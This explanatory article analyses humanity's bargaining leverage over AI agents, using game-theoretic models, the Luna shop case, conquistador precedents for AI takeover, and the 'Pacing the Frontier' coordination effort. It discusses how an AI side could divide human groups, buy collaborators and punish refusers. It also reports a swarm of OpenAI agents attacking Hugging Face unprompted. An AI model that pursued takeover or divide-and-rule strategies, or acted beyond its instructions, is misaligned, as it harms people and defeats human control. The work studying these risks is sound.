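# Can a divided humanity use its leverage over AI agents?

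## Leverage, refusal and the threat point

AI agents are computer programs, built around a large AI model, that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. They send messages, place orders, write software and spend money. Much of this work depends on things that people control, such as labour, electricity, computer chips and the legal standing to sign a contract. People could in principle refuse to supply these things until the agents, or the companies behind them, accept terms such as a share of the income or limits on what agents may do. Leverage is the ability to make the other party worse off, either by withholding something it needs or by acting against it.

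Control of the world's labour and electricity is split among many states, firms and individuals, and each may gain by dealing with AI agents while the others refuse. Writers on the subject disagree about how much this division reduces humanity's leverage.

### What an AI agent needs from people

Andon Labs, an AI start-up, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and left the rest to an AI agent named Luna, blooloop reported. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It could not mind the shop floor itself, so it posted job listings, interviewed applicants by telephone and hired staff.

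Luna needed people for legal acts as well. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that humans had helped with signing the lease and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits (SFist, 2026). Andon Labs formally employs the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Luna also needs computing power. It runs on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, and etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) put the cost of the AI at about $20,000 after five months, roughly equal to the shop's revenue.

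Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* reported that Luna lost track of its own attendance policy and needed regular steering from a member of Andon Labs' staff, and that its bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. The company also stepped in several times over employment law, according to etailment. These reports on Luna's first months suggest that an agent in late 2026 can do most of the office work of a small shop under supervision, though it may lose money. That is a weaker claim than Petersson's, who describes his company's shops and cafés as businesses without human decision-makers.

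Agents also buy things without a person approving each purchase. By October 2026, they had made more than 138 million payments on Base, a blockchain, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The count in mid-2025 was about 1,500. More than 87 per cent of the payments that Chainalysis examined were for ten cents or less, according to *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* (wallstreet-online). A developer gives the agent a budget, and the agent spends it on computing power, web data, programming tools and the services of other AI models. Agents can also advertise errands to people on the website RentAHuman, though *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes its success as "symbolic for now".

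Petersson expects AI systems to need people for some time. He told TIME that they will create a great deal of economic value but "will be bottlenecked by physical labor". Workers can also depend on an AI employer. Mint reported that one of Luna's employees told TIME he found the arrangement nauseating but stayed because he needed work.

Luna spends its owner's money, and its owner signs on its behalf, so "the AI side" here means AI agents together with the people they serve. The calculations below would be the same for agents that pursued their own goals.

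### How the threat point decides the split

Bargaining has a broad meaning in this literature. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which is about AI systems bargaining with one another, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in counting any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits and diplomacy. In a bargaining problem, two parties can both gain by cooperating but differ over how to divide the gain, and each has something else it would do if they failed to agree. What a party would get then is its threat point, which economists also call the disagreement point.

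The mathematician John Nash published the standard theory of bargaining in 1950. He set out four conditions for a reasonable division. No other division should make one party better off without making the other worse off. Parties in identical positions should get identical shares. Changing the units in which a party measures its payoff should not affect the outcome, and neither should removing options the parties would not have chosen. Nash proved that the only rule meeting all four conditions is to choose the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their threat points.

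Suppose that cooperation is worth V in total, and that to each party twice as much money is twice as good. Write h for the humans' threat point and a for the AI side's. If the humans get x, the AI side gets V − x, and Nash's rule picks the x that makes (x − h) × (V − x − a) as large as possible. The solution is

x = h + (V − h − a) / 2

In words, each party receives its threat point and the two halve whatever remains.

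In an invented example, a worker adds $200 a day to the shop's income and could earn $100 a day elsewhere. If the shop can find nobody else, it gets nothing from the post when talks fail. That leaves $100 to split beyond what the two sides would get without a deal, so the worker earns $150, which is the $100 available elsewhere plus half the surplus. If a second, equally good applicant offers to work for $100, the shop can make $100 a day without the first worker. There is then no surplus to split, and the first worker earns $100. The wage falls because the shop's threat point has risen from $0 to $100, even though the shop needs a worker as much as before.

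*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to describe two sources of leverage over an AI. The AI may depend on what humans supply, or humans may be able to harm it if bargaining fails. The two add up, so if an AI could produce 70 per cent of its full output without human help, and humans could destroy output worth a further 10 per cent, an AI that cared nothing for people would concede at most 40 per cent of the available resources. Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to shrink as AI becomes more capable, but this is an assumption of the model, not a result.

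The equal split is also an assumption. A party that is more patient or quicker to commit may take more than half of the gain, and Mohseni gives the AI a weight to allow for this. With a weight of 0.8 and the same straightforward valuation of money, humans would get a fifth of the gain.

### Ten groups and one refusal

Most of Mohseni's results treat humanity as a single bargainer. To see the effect of division, suppose that ten human groups, such as countries or large firms, face the AI side. Cooperation is worth 100 to the AI side, the groups get nothing if bargaining fails, and the two sides split the gain at stake equally. One group willing to deal can supply enough for the AI side to produce 30 of the 100, two can supply enough for 60, and three can supply everything it needs. The AI side therefore loses 100 if all ten groups refuse, 70 if nine refuse, 40 if eight refuse, and nothing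 if seven or fewer refuse.

| Groups that refuse | Loss to the AI side | AI side's threat point | Refusers win in total | Each refuser wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| 9 | 70 | 30 | 35 | 3.89 |
| 8 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 2.50 |
| 7 or fewer | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out whatever the AI side pays to the groups that deal with it. The numbers are invented, and a different pattern of losses would give different totals, but Mohseni's model gives a result similar to the bottom row. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its threat point, however much the AI depends on the input. The groups undercut one another, as the two applicants did at the shop. In the example, the AI side cannot produce anything without human help, yet seven groups that refuse together still win nothing.

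### Why each group may leave

All ten groups do better in the top row than in any other, but that doesn't guarantee they will reach it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When all members of a group enjoy a result whether or not they helped to win it, each does best by leaving the others to contribute. Self-interested members will then contribute too little or nothing, even though they all want the result. Olson held that large groups overcome this only by compulsion or by "selective incentives", his term for rewards and penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Trade unions were among his main examples. A higher wage goes to everyone in the plant, so unions sought compulsory membership and offered benefits to members alone. Small groups have better prospects because one member's share of the result may be large enough to justify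 the effort.

Refusal is easier to sustain in the ten-group example than in Olson's problem, because only the refusers share in what the refusal wins. Some terms could not be limited to refusers. A safety rule that binds AI agents everywhere protects every group, whether or not it refused. If the winnings were split evenly among all ten groups regardless of who refused, a group that left a refusal of ten would still collect 3.50, a tenth of the 35 won by the other nine. Any private payment above 1.50 would then make it better off leaving. When only refusers share, the payment has to exceed 5.

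The size of the private payment also determines what kind of game the groups are playing. Suppose the AI side pays 6 to any group whose departure weakens the refusal, and 1 to any group that deals after the refusal has failed. A group that refuses gets 5 if the other nine also refuse, 3.89 if eight do, 2.50 if seven do, and nothing if fewer do. A group that deals gets 6 in the first three cases and 1 in the last. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each group does better by dealing whatever the others do, so all ten deal and each gets 1, when each would have got 5 if all had refused.

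If the payment is cut from 6 to 4, a group still prefers to deal when even one other group has stopped refusing, because 4 is slightly more than 3.89. But if the other nine are refusing, it does better to join them and get 5. Refusal by everyone and dealing by everyone are now both stable. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In the usual illustration, Rousseau's stag hunt, the hunters will catch a stag if they all hold their places, but a hunter who suspects that the others will leave does better to chase a hare.

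The distinction affects what could sustain a joint refusal. Groups in an assurance game need good reason to believe that the others will refuse, and a public pledge or a reliable way of checking on one another may provide it. In a prisoner's dilemma that belief doesn't help, because a group that is certain the other nine will refuse still gains by abandoning the refusal. The payoffs themselves have to change, for instance through a fine of more than 1 on any group that takes the 6.

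### The effective threat point

The top row of the table assumes that all ten groups would carry out their refusal. But an AI side with any foresight will bargain on the basis of the refusal it expects to face. If both sides can see that two groups will deal regardless, the AI side can count on 60 without an agreement, and the other eight groups have 20 to win between them instead of 50. The 60 is the AI side's effective threat point, which is its threat point after accounting for expected defections.

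Possible defections can weaken a joint refusal even when none is certain. Suppose that each group has a 90 per cent chance of keeping up its refusal, independently of the others. All ten would then hold out about 35 per cent of the time, exactly nine about 39 per cent and exactly eight about 19 per cent. The AI side's average loss would be roughly 70, so if the two sides settle in advance based on that average, the ten groups win about 35 in total. At 80 per cent reliability they win about 21, and at 70 per cent about 10. A joint refusal by ten groups can therefore be weak even when each group is fairly dependable. The calculation assumes independence for simplicity. That assumption would be wrong in the assurance game above, where one group's departure gives every other group a reason to follow.

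The effective threat point also depends on how many people or companies hold the input. Anyone in San Francisco who wants a shop job can do Luna's shop-floor work, but few companies make AI models capable of running the shop. When an input has only a few holders, fewer parties can break a joint refusal to supply it.

### Four views

There are four main positions on whether humans can use their leverage over AI agents:

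- A divided humanity has little leverage, because the AI side will nearly always find enough people, firms or states willing to deal with it.
- Humans can coordinate a refusal, because treaties, contracts and shared expectations can make refusing the better choice for each party as long as enough others refuse.
- A few refusals can be enough, because some of what AI agents need comes from so few holders that those holders can withhold it without the rest of humanity.
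- Humans should trade with AI agents instead of refusing, because, as the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue, rights to hold property and make contracts would let both sides gain from repeated exchange.

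## The view that a divided humanity has little leverage

Writers who think a divided humanity has little leverage argue that an AI side indifferent to people will give them no more than it would lose without them. The most it will give therefore falls as AI systems learn to do without people. These writers also argue that people can get something in return for what they supply only if the AI side cannot get the same thing from someone else. Mohseni models both arguments for an AI side made up of AI systems with their own goals.

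### How dependent an AI has to be

Mohseni's model divides one unit of resources between humans and an AI. Independence, written θ, is the fraction of the AI's full output that it could produce without human cooperation. Conflict cost, written γ, is the fraction of that full output that the AI would lose in a conflict with humans if bargaining failed. Mohseni's standard for whether humans do well is the share of resources that would leave them as well off as they were before AI existed.

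Humans can be as well off as they were before AI with much less than all the resources, because AI makes resources more productive in human hands. In Mohseni's calculations, humans with a share x of resources get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of their resources. Before AI, they had everything (x = 1) at a productivity of 1, for a payoff of 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They get the same payoff whenever sx = 1, so they need a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources four times as productive, that share is 0.25.

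Theorem 1 compares this need with what the AI would pay. An AI with no care for humans gives up resources only to keep its own output from falling. Human cooperation adds 1 − θ of full output, so the AI will pay at most that much. Humans can end up better off than before AI only if

share humans need < 1 − θ

If humans need a share of 0.25, a bargain can protect them only if the AI's independence is below 0.75. An AI that could produce 60 per cent of its output alone would accept a human share of up to 0.40, which leaves room for such a bargain. An AI that could produce 80 per cent alone would accept at most 0.20, so even skilful negotiation could not get humans 0.25. This assumes that a share of 0.25 is also enough to maintain the human labour, institutions and infrastructure on which the AI relies.

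If humans can damage the AI in a conflict, the ceiling rises to 1 − θ + γ, where γ is the size of the damage. With damage of 0.1, humans could protect themselves as long as the AI's independence was no higher than 0.85. Between 0.75 and 0.85, however, the AI would do better if there were no humans at all, and it makes concessions to them only to avoid the damage. Mohseni does not count such a relationship as mutually beneficial.

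The first condition does not depend on the AI's capability. An AI that becomes twice as productive doubles what it could make alone, but it also doubles what human cooperation adds, so a very capable AI that still needs people has to keep offering them something in return. Capability does affect the conflict cost as a share of the AI's output, γ. If the AI's output grows tenfold and humans can still destroy only the same absolute amount, γ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the limit on independence drops from 0.85 to 0.76.

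Theorem 1 shows when a protective bargain is possible, but humans may still fail to get one. If a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half of what they had before AI, an AI with almost all the bargaining power could hold them to a share of about 0.095, well short of the 0.25 they need. This is true even if the AI could produce nothing alone. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A protective bargain was possible in 62.3 per cent of them, but exchange alone left humans better off than before AI in only 36.8 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

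The pessimistic conclusion depends on Mohseni's assumption that AI will become more independent of humans as it becomes more capable, because AI may come to do all the work that humans do and robots may take over the supply chain for computing. Mohseni accepts that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, as the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have suggested, in which case AI's dependence on humans need not end. Horses are a precedent for the opposite outcome, since the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

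Economic growth helps humans as long as the AI needs anything from them. If resources became twenty times as productive in human hands, humans would need a share of only 0.05, and exchange could protect them until the AI's independence reached 0.95, provided their upkeep took no more than that share. Mohseni replies that an AI that needs nothing from people, and has nothing to fear from them, loses output on every unit of resources it leaves them, however little they need. This is correct for a fully independent AI, but how long humans keep some leverage before that point depends on whether the AI's independence rises faster than human needs fall, which the theorem does not settle.

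### Why interchangeable suppliers win nothing

Proposition 8 is the part of Mohseni's argument most relevant to a divided humanity. Under this proposition, identical suppliers get only their threat points because of how they would bid.

Suppose an AI needs an input worth 100 to it, any one of three human groups can supply all of it, and each group would get 10 if it made no deal. Each group names the payoff it wants, and the AI buys from the group that asks for the least. If the cheapest offer is 40, the two groups left out get 10 each, and either could do better by asking for 39. The same reasoning applies to every figure above 10. The bidding is stable only when the winning group gets 10, the same as it would get without a deal.

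The 100 does not affect the result. If the groups have different threat points, the winner gets at most the second-lowest of them. With threat points of 10, 15 and 30, the winner gets at most 15.

Mohseni uses this to answer the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most humans may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni agrees that humans would then add something to production. But each human group can collect the value of its contribution only if the AI cannot get it from other humans. Competition among AIs for human partners would push the price back up, though never above 1 − θ.

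The proposition depends more on spare supply than on the number of groups. In the ten-group example, three groups can supply everything the AI side needs, so seven are always available to undercut them. If the AI side needed all ten, nobody could replace a group that held out, and each could demand a substantial payment. The proposition also assumes that the groups set their terms separately. Mohseni notes that the result would not apply to a coalition with joint control of the input, and that whoever controls such a chokepoint has the leverage. Proposition 8 therefore applies to suppliers who have failed to coordinate, and it doesn't show that they must fail.

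### Fighting in parts

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) offers an account of that failure. It models a conflict between two movements. One wants to restrict AI to uses that assist people instead of replacing them, and the other wants to deploy AI without such limits. The second movement, mainly companies and their backers, is the AI side, and the battles are contests such as lawsuits, strikes and votes on regulation.

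The model is a version of the gambler's ruin, a standard problem in probability. Two players bet one coin a round until one has no coins left. In Park and Tegmark's version, a movement holds one coin for each part it has split into. The human movement has m parts and the AI movement has n. Each battle transfers a coin from the loser to the winner, and the conflict ends when one movement has none.

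Splitting up gives a movement more coins but makes it weaker in each battle. Let the human movement have a total strength of 1, divided equally among its m parts, and let the AI side have a total strength of s, divided among its n parts. The odds that humans win a battle are the strength of one human part over the strength of one opposing part, or (1/m) ÷ (s/n). The odds against them are therefore

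k = sm/n

The human movement's chance of winning the whole conflict is

q = (1 − k^m) / (1 − k^(m+n))

unless k is exactly 1, in which case the chance is m/(m + n). With an AI side four times as strong as the humans and split into ten parts, a united human movement has k = 0.4. Its chance of winning is 0.6 divided by a number very close to 1, or 0.60. The table gives the results for other numbers of human parts, and for an AI side that is only as strong as the humans.

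| Parts of the human movement | Wins each battle, AI strength 4 | Wins the conflict, AI strength 4 | Wins each battle, AI strength 1 | Wins the conflict, AI strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.008 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Against the stronger opponent, a human movement split into two parts still has a 0.56 chance of winning each battle. But it has to get ten victories ahead before it falls two behind, and it usually fails. With five parts, it loses two battles out of three and has almost no chance over a long conflict. Park and Tegmark prove more generally that if the opponent is strong enough, complete unity gives the best chance of winning, and that this chance falls towards zero as the number of parts grows.

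Against an opponent of equal strength, four parts do better than one, with a 0.97 chance of success compared with 0.90. This is because a united movement has a single coin and is finished if it loses the first battle, while a movement in four parts can survive several early defeats. The case for unity in this model therefore depends on the AI side being strong. Park and Tegmark think it is, because the industry has money and its products keep improving, but they do not estimate s. In practice, one defeat probably would not finish a united movement, and a model that let it recover would make unity look better against both weak and strong opponents.

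The model's figure of 0.60 depends partly on division among the AI companies, which lets a united humanity fight them one at a time. If the companies also united, there would be a single battle, and humans with a quarter of the AI side's strength would have a 0.20 probability of winning it.

Park and Tegmark support their view with historical examples. In his first Italian campaign, Napoleon defeated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians with 38,000 troops by separating the two armies and fighting them in turn. The packaging industry created Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity that encouraged people to see waste as a matter of individual behaviour. Park and Tegmark say this split environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who wanted less packaging. They call their evidence preliminary. They selected cases in which division mattered and did not look for divided movements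 that won, so the examples illustrate their model but do not test it.

### Why people decline to unite

If unity helps so much, a movement's members need a reason to refuse it. In Park and Tegmark's model, uniting costs each member an amount c at once. Victory brings each member a benefit b in every later period, and members discount future benefits at a rate r. Any member can veto the move to unity. A member supports it if

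(b/c) × (gain in the chance of winning) / (e^r − 1) > 1

Against an AI side of strength 4, merging two parts into one raises the chance of winning by about 0.21. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a member would accept a cost of up to about 4.2 years' worth of the benefit. Park and Tegmark identify five kinds of member who would refuse:

- Myopic members care much less about the future than about the present. With a discount rate of 50 per cent a year, the most a member would pay falls from 4.2 years' worth of the benefit to a third of one year's.
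- Naive members underestimate how much they would lose if the AI side won. Park and Tegmark give the example of digital artists, many of whom took AI image generators for hype in 2022 and faced much better ones a year later.
- Collaborationist members expect to gain from the AI side's victory, so they oppose unity even when it costs them nothing.
- Defeatist members overestimate the AI side. Someone who thought its strength was 20 would put a united movement's chance at about 1 in 2,000 and see little point in paying for it.
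- Complacent members underestimate the AI side. Someone who thought its strength was 1 would expect two separate parts to win with a probability of 0.96 and would not pay to merge them.

Better information could correct naivety, defeatism and complacency, and Park and Tegmark write partly to provide it. They believe that a divided humanity would probably lose, but they don't believe it has to stay divided. Information is less useful against collaboration when people are right that collaborating benefits them. Park and Tegmark mention AI specialists who are offered salaries of $900,000. A specialist who takes such a job may well gain from the AI side's success. The AI side can turn other people into collaborators in the same way, by paying them.

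The veto makes unity harder to reach in the model than in reality, where coalitions can form without everyone's consent. But it also makes unity easier in another respect, because nobody can enjoy its benefits without contributing when unity requires every member's contribution. Members of a real movement would face Mancur Olson's free-rider problem, so even those who judged the AI side's strength correctly might hold back.

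### The conquistadors and their allies

Park and Tegmark's battles are between humans and the companies that deploy AI. Daniel Kokotajlo considers how an AI might recruit some humans against others. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, he argues that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a much larger society, and gives three sixteenth-century examples.

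Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he made the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and, on Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor, gave orders through him, had him killed, and then took the capital, Cuzco, in alliance with some of the Inca generals. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and also with local allies.

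Kokotajlo credits these successes to somewhat better technology combined with experience in strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors could turn local groups against one another, so they did not have to be more powerful than everyone else combined. He suggests that an AI takeover could likewise be a conflict between humans and other humans with AI advisers, in which the advisers end up in charge. The conquerors were also divided, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

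Historians give the local allies at least as much weight. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall regards the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives", who had their own political aims. A 2021 Oxford University Press blog post likewise rejected the story that Cortés and 500 Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire, and pointed to the tens of thousands of Mesoamericans who served as guides, warriors and translators. In Peru, much of the Inca elite welcomed the Spanish as liberators, according to a study quoted in Macmillan's history textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*.

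These alliances only partly resemble defection from a joint refusal. The textbook describes the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's best-known allies, as former subjects of the Aztecs, whereas Penn State University Press describes Tlaxcala as a city-state still independent of the Aztec alliance when the Spanish arrived. If Tlaxcala was independent, it had no joint refusal to defect from. It was at odds with Tenochtitlan before Cortés came, and he offered it a chance to win. An AI side could likewise exploit existing rivalries between states or firms, without having to break up any agreement among them.

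Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish later broke their treaties with their native allies and ruled the whole region. A group that accepts a private offer from the AI side may therefore be giving up a lasting position for a temporary gain. Groups that expected this would value the offer less, which would make a joint refusal easier to maintain.

Historians disagree about how much division contributed to the outcome. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists it alongside epidemics and the conquistadors' boldness, firearms and horses. Jason Sharman of Cambridge gives disease more weight than military superiority, according to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of his book. Sharman points out that Europeans built large land empires in this period only in the Americas and held mostly small coastal footholds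 in Africa and Asia.

Kokotajlo first responded to the argument about disease by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He dropped that limit after reading three long histories. He relies partly on Afonso, who succeeded without an epidemic's help. But Afonso took ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them, which fits Sharman's account as well as Kokotajlo's. Afonso's success is evidence that a small force with local allies can seize valuable positions, but weaker evidence that it can subdue a large population that disease has not already weakened. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

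The conquest of the Americas is also evidence against the idea that unity protects. Alistair Hennessy, of the University of Warwick's Centre for Caribbean Studies, observes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly to the Spanish and their allies, while nomadic and jungle peoples remained unconquered for centuries. Pizarro could command the Inca empire by holding its emperor captive, but scattered groups had no common ruler to capture. Difficult terrain and the lack of gold may explain some of the difference. Even so, if humanity negotiated through a single body, the AI side would need to deceive or buy off only that body.

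## The view that refusal can be coordinated

Some writers are more hopeful about joint refusal. They accept that companies and countries now act separately, but think many would refuse if they could count on the others to do the same. On this view, refusal is mainly an assurance game, like the ten-group example with a payment of 4.

### The call to pace AI development

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about the speed of AI research. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that society may need a way to gain time. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally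 slow", and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no individual actor is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an assurance game, a party that privately wants to refuse waits until it expects the others to refuse, and they may be waiting for the same reason. Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply this idea to human rights law. If officials know what the law forbids and know that their colleagues know it too, each can better predict how the others will respond when a government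 orders them to violate someone's rights.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) goes further and proposes a plan. He argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He proposes that companies take longer over safeguards, but not that they stop training models.

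Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with an employee's access who would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better when evaluators can verify them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

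The argument implies that each company and country would slow down if the others did, though neither Amodei nor the other signatories claim this of every party. Both documents also concern only the pace of AI development, and slowing it is one kind of refusal. AI companies would do the refusing, by withholding computing power and research from their own next models. In a dispute over labour or electricity for agents already at work, the same companies would be on the agents' side.

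### A ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast studies a similar problem between citizens and their rulers. He argues that limits on a ruler last only if the ruler gains by respecting them. In his model, a ruler can take wealth from one group of citizens and share some of it with another, and fails only if both groups resist. In the comparison with joint refusal, the AI side (AI agents and the people they serve) takes the ruler's place.

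The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui tested the model in a laboratory in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012). The table shows the payoffs they used. Each entry gives the payoff to the ruler, then to group A, then to group B.

| The ruler's choice | Both groups accept | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong neither group | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
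| Wrong A and pay B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Wrong B and pay A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Wrong both groups | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

A group that resists loses 1 whether or not it succeeds. A ruler who wrongs one group takes 6 from it. Of that, 3 is wasted, 1 goes to the other group, and the ruler keeps 2.

If the ruler wrongs both groups, they are in an assurance game. Each gets 7 if both resist and 2 if both accept, but a group that resists alone gets only 1. If the ruler instead wrongs A and pays B, B gets 9 by accepting and at most 8 by resisting, so a self-interested B accepts whatever A does. A can expect this, so it accepts too. This is a divide-and-rule offer, made to some members of a group and not to others so that their joint resistance fails. With these numbers, the ruler would not even need to pay B, because B would get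 8 by accepting and 7 by helping A resist.

Weingast's solution depends on the groups meeting the same ruler again and again. Suppose that each group helps the other for as long as the other has always helped in the past. If either group ever accepts a wrong, cooperation ends and the ruler wrongs both groups from then on. When the ruler offers to pay B, B can take 9 now and get 2 in every later round, or it can resist, get 7 now and get 8 in every later round. Write d for the value that B places on a payoff one round away, as a fraction of the same payoff today. B does better by resisting if

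7 + 8d/(1 − d) > 9 + 2d/(1 − d)

which holds whenever d is above 1/4. Even a fairly impatient group would turn down the ruler's offer, provided that it believed the other group was following the same rule. But if each group expects the other to accept every time, accepting remains stable as well. Repetition can therefore turn B's choice into part of an assurance game, though it does not guarantee that the groups will reach the better outcome.

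The groups also have to agree that the ruler has committed a wrong. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) models citizens who can remove a ruler only if enough of them rebel. When each citizen has only private information about the ruler's performance, such as their own standard of living, they find it hard to coordinate a credible threat. Firms and states that deal with AI agents would face the same difficulty if each could see only its own contracts.

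### Laboratory tests

Cason and Mui's experiment involved 522 students at universities in Australia and the United States, including 144 from an earlier study. In each group of three, one student played the ruler and two played the responders, though the roles had neutral labels. Some students got new partners in every round. Others kept the same partners for eight rounds, for fifty rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In some sessions, after seeing the ruler's choice, each responder could send the other a message saying whether they intended to resist. The messages were not binding, and the ruler could not see them.

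When the ruler tried to wrong both responders in the first ten rounds, they defeated 69 per cent of the attempts by resisting together. Rulers then mostly stopped trying to wrong both, and after the tenth round 95.5 per cent of the wrongs were divide-and-rule attempts. The next table gives average results after the first twenty rounds. Its last two columns show how often both responders resisted a divide-and-rule attempt.

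| Partners | Ruler wrongs someone, no messages | Ruler wrongs someone, messages | Both resist, no messages | Both resist, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New each round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same until the die ends play | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Same for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Messages lowered the rate of wrongs in all four arrangements. Repetition without messages had a clear effect only in the fifty-round groups. In groups whose game ended on a die roll, the difference from strangers could be due to chance. Results also varied widely between sessions. In one of the six fifty-round sessions with messages, responders resisted together 89 per cent of the time, while in the other five they did so at most 15 per cent of the time.

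The most informative message came from the favoured responder, whom the ruler was paying. Joint resistance followed in at most 4 per cent of cases when only the victim promised to resist, but in 48 to 70 per cent when both responders did, depending on the arrangement. Some favoured responders gave up money to help the victim, which a purely self-interested player would never do in a single round. Cason and Mui explain this by supposing that some people dislike the ruler's conduct enough to pay to stop it.

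These promises were useful but not very reliable. Across the four arrangements, when both responders promised to resist, both did so about 59 per cent of the time. If they were equally reliable and acted independently, each kept the promise about 77 per cent of the time. In the ten-group example, groups that reliable would win about 17, compared with 50 if all were certain to refuse.

Repetition also helped the ruler, who could punish a favoured responder for resisting. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the ruler wronged someone in at least six rounds. Both responders resisted at the start of 13 of these games, and in 10 of them the ruler then switched to wronging the responder who had previously received the payment. In a variant without messages, Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels every round so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted. Joint resistance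 rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent.

An AI side that kept records of who had refused to deal with it could retaliate in the same way. Refusing openly reassures other refusers, but it may also show the AI side whom to target. Private messages avoided the problem in the laboratory, but large groups of states or firms would find it harder to keep their plans secret.

Fuller conversation seems to help more than a yes-or-no message. In Cason and Mui's *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when responders could write freely. In their separate experiment on repeated play, groups made every decision, and the rates of resistance and divide-and-rule were the same as among individuals. This makes the results more relevant to firms and states, which also decide as groups. However, the favoured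 responder gained only 1 from the ruler's payment, and participants at Purdue University typically earned between US$25 and US$40 per session. We cannot tell from these experiments how many promises would survive a much larger bribe.

### Cheap words and parties that prefer to race

The main objection to the view that refusal can be coordinated is that agreeing in words is easy, and some parties prefer to defect whatever the others do. Elon Musk endorsed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for the AI industry to slow down, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares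 to the public. The newsletter writer Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own pursuit of superintelligence pushes others to race.

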